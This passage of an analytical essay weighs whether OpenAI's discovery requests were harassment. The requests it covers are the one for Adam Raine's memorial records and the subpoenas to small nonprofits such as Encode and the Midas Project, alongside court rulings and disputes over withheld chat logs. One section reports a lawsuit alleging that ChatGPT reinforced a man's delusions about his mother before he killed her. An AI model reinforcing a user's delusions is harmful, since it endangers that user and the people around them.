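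The breadth of the request is the best evidence of intent to harass. Names would have been enough to find witnesses, but OpenAI also asked for recordings of Adam's memorial, and few requests would upset his parents more. However, "all documents" and "including but not limited to" are stock phrases in discovery requests on any subject. OpenAI also wanted the names of Adam's bus drivers over five years. That is excessive, but it is hard to see how it would frighten anyone, and it suggests the lawyers were working through a checklist.

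The request arrived five months after Adam's death and four days before his father testified to the Senate. That timing could look like pressure, but defendants often send requests early, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's lawyers chose the date because of the hearing.

Edelson also said that OpenAI had produced no documents by November 2025. If so, the company was asking a bereaved family for guestbooks while handing over nothing itself. It's hard to tell whether this was a refusal or an ordinary delay without knowing when the parents sent their own requests. They had to wait before sending them, OpenAI then had at least 30 days to respond, and lawyers often agree to extensions, so a lawsuit filed in late August would be unlikely to yield many documents before October.

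The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, discussed below, might have come from lawyers who are always this aggressive and whom the company didn't supervise closely, though he wasn't sure that was any better. The same may be true of the memorial request, and on the available evidence this is more likely than a plan to frighten the parents. That explanation wouldn't excuse OpenAI, which could have publicly withdrawn the request once the newspaper reported it.

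If OpenAI wanted to deter the parents, it failed. Matthew Raine testified as planned, and in October he and his wife accused the company of more serious misconduct. Seven more lawsuits followed about two weeks after the story appeared, so the publicity didn't stop other families from suing, though nobody knows how many decided not to.

The request may well have caused some distress, which is a separate question from whether it deterred anyone. The parents could object through an experienced law firm, which limited the practical pressure on them. Adam's friends had less protection, and a teenager who read that OpenAI wanted the guestbook might reasonably have worried that its lawyers would call.

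Section 2031.060 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge protect people from "unwarranted annoyance, embarrassment, or oppression" in discovery. That standard is close to the everyday meaning of harassment, but a judge can find that part of a request meets it without finding that anyone intended to harass. The demand for videos was the part most likely to meet it.

### The subpoenas to nonprofits

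The allegation of a pattern is based mainly on OpenAI's dispute with Elon Musk, a co-founder who sued to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business. In April 2025 OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of a "harassment campaign", according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. OpenAI then began looking for evidence that he was behind its other critics.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas. They include Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

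Encode is an AI policy group with three staff. It had filed an amicus brief in the Musk case, which is a submission by an outsider offering the court its views. It had also worked on SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to be more transparent and protects whistleblowers. thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post highly critical of the company, reproduces the nine requests that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received. Five concern links with Musk or others OpenAI suspected of working with him, and a sixth concerns bids to buy OpenAI. The other three go much further:

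- the identity of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI"

Calvin said that a question about Musk might have been in good faith and was simple to answer, because Musk had no involvement with Encode. But he was troubled by the demand for his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, while the bill was still under debate. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He told Field that free legal representation had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

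The Midas Project is even smaller. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, said it had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. The group had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a report on the company's history, and organised an open letter about the restructuring. On 19 August 2025 a process server came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for the organisation.

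OpenAI's lawyers wanted the names of all the Midas Project's funders and everything it had on OpenAI's governance. Johnston said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Some former employees had talked to him in confidence.

His lawyer advised him that he didn't have to produce everything, and as of October he hadn't. But when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. His experience suggests that a broad request can do harm even when the recipient can object to it. The Raines were less exposed to this kind of harm, since they had chosen to sue and already had lawyers.

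### OpenAI's defence and its critics

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He said Encode's support for Musk raised legitimate questions about who was funding Encode, and that a subpoena was "a routine step in litigation". When critics pointed to the demand for "all" documents on SB 53, he replied that this was standard language, which lawyers on both sides negotiate down. He also said the deputy worked for the law firm's usual delivery service and had called Calvin beforehand.

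Kwon is right that lawyers often start with broad requests and then negotiate, but that only works if the negotiation takes place. Calvin said Encode sent a written objection and OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, Encode denied having some of the material and refused to supply the rest, and "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." On either account, Encode, a three-person nonprofit, had to find lawyers to deal with requests that OpenAI then dropped.

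Michael Page, a former litigator, made the most detailed case against Kwon's defence. He had worked at OpenAI and later with several of the nonprofits, so he isn't neutral. Page accepted that the countersuit gave OpenAI a right to relevant information about Musk from third parties if its requests were narrow and well founded. He argued that these requests were neither. Encode's brief had already disclosed who funded it. Three of the other groups, including the Midas Project, had filed no brief in the case. All of the groups had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and all had publicly criticised Musk too.

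The San Francisco Foundation's account supports Page. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk, but still received a subpoena. OpenAI was entitled to check whether that was true, but it didn't need all of the foundation's information on OpenAI's structure to do so.

Legal experts disagreed about how unusual the subpoenas were. Page thought it "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena a nonprofit over an amicus brief, and Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases. David Zarfes, a law professor, thought such subpoenas were not so unusual, but he was hardly defending them, since he also considered them oppressive. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, similarly said the approach might suit a fight between two huge companies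 but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits.

Kwon and Zarfes were talking about the nonprofits, not the Raines. Neither said that asking for a memorial guestbook was routine.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the company. He wrote that speaking up might put his whole career at risk, but that "this doesn't seem great", and warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He compared the subpoenas with an earlier crisis over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI. He said the company had recognised that those agreements were a mistake and corrected it. This time, Kwon defended the company's actions.

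### What the judges said

There is no known ruling on the subpoenas to the nonprofits. The closest ruling concerns Musk's February 2025 offer to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion and Meta's possible involvement in it.

The court at first sided with OpenAI, ruling on 9 July 2025 that discovery about the offer was relevant to the case, according to Quartz. OpenAI had already subpoenaed Meta, which objected that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk instead of burdening an outsider. After the lawyers conferred four times, OpenAI went to court.

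*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that by 29 August a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial disputes in federal court, had blocked further discovery on the offer and Meta's role for the time being. Field quotes what appears to be the same decision, in which the judge was reconsidering because of the amount of discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

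That is judicial criticism of the breadth of OpenAI's discovery, but it doesn't establish that the subpoenas to Encode or the Midas Project were unlawful. It may also explain why OpenAI didn't pursue those subpoenas, since some of the information it wanted from the nonprofits concerned the same offer.

A month earlier Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, had written that both sides "have repeatedly over-litigated this case", according to MLex's *OpenAI defenses in Musk lawsuit over nonprofit status narrowed by US judge* (2025).

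### OpenAI's own records

Critics also accuse OpenAI of withholding its own evidence. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Edelson also leads that case.

The estate says OpenAI declined to give it Soelberg's full chat history (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). Soelberg made some of the chats public by posting videos of himself scrolling through them, but those chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. The missing chats could therefore matter a great deal to either side.

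Dataconomy (2025) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason. In its public statement, OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings, but did not mention the chats.

OpenAI's refusal to give the Adams estate another person's chats is awkward for the company because in the Raine case it relied on what Bloomberg Law quotes as a "full reading" of Adam Raine's chat history. The cases differ, though, because Adam's parents already had his chats. The estate's original complaint accused OpenAI of withholding the chats, so OpenAI had refused before the lawsuit began, when it had no duty to provide discovery. Refusing a formal discovery request would be stronger evidence that it was hiding something.

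Better evidence comes from the copyright lawsuits that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted ChatGPT logs, and the two sides had settled on a sample of 20 million. According to The National Law Review, OpenAI changed course in October 2025 and offered only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. It argued that the others were irrelevant and that handing them over would needlessly invade users' privacy. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this argument in November, and the district judge later upheld her decision.

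The memorial request became public in October, the same month OpenAI changed course, and the Raines could have applied both of the company's arguments to the guestbooks. The inconsistency shows that OpenAI's lawyers understood the privacy objection, though it isn't unusual, since litigants often ask for a lot and offer little. The copyright court could have the logs de-identified before the publishers saw them, but de-identifying a guestbook would remove the names, which are what the other side wants.

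Wang's later orders were more critical. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases, reported that in March 2026 she found that an OpenAI witness had been badly prepared for his deposition, and that his answers and a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" it. It also reported that in June she gave OpenAI a day to produce exhibits it had left out of an earlier production, or pay $100 a day. Judges don't usually need to threaten a penalty to get exhibits, though this one would be trivial for OpenAI.

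In July The New York Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence in bad faith and asked for sanctions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Because this accusation comes from opponents, it deserves less weight than Wang's findings.

### Had OpenAI turned to aggressive litigation?

The Atlantic argued in November 2025 that it had, and correctly predicted many more lawsuits against the company. Bernard and Hendrix noted that the eight state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 shared lawyers and large passages of text.

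The description of OpenAI as aggressive also holds up, and the court orders of 2026 strengthen it. It is harder to show that the company had changed, which would require a comparison with how it handled discovery in earlier cases. The countersuit, the subpoenas to Meta and the nonprofits, and the memorial request all came between April and early October 2025. That timing could suggest a change, but OpenAI was also facing more serious lawsuits that year. Law360 reports that in April the judge in the Musk case set an expedited schedule with a trial in March 2026, so both sides had to fit their discovery into a few months.

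The Raines' position also differs from the nonprofits'. Adam's parents are suing for damages and have made his relationships part of their case, so OpenAI is entitled to some private information. The nonprofits had not sued anyone, and OpenAI wanted to know whom they talked to about laws and corporate plans that affected it. Its justification was much weaker in their case, and the danger to free speech was greater. In the Soelberg and copyright disputes, the complaint is that OpenAI handed over too little information. That may be bad conduct, but it hardly helps explain why OpenAI's lawyers asked for a guestbook.

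The memorial request resembles the nonprofit subpoenas. In both disputes, OpenAI's lawyers could legitimately have asked a narrow question, but they requested "all documents" on a subject, in terms that would reveal the names of many people outside the case. This similarity makes it less likely that they singled out the Raines for cruelty. It also makes the memorial request harder to excuse as an isolated mistake, because a federal judge had objected to the breadth of OpenAI's discovery two weeks before Edelson received the request.
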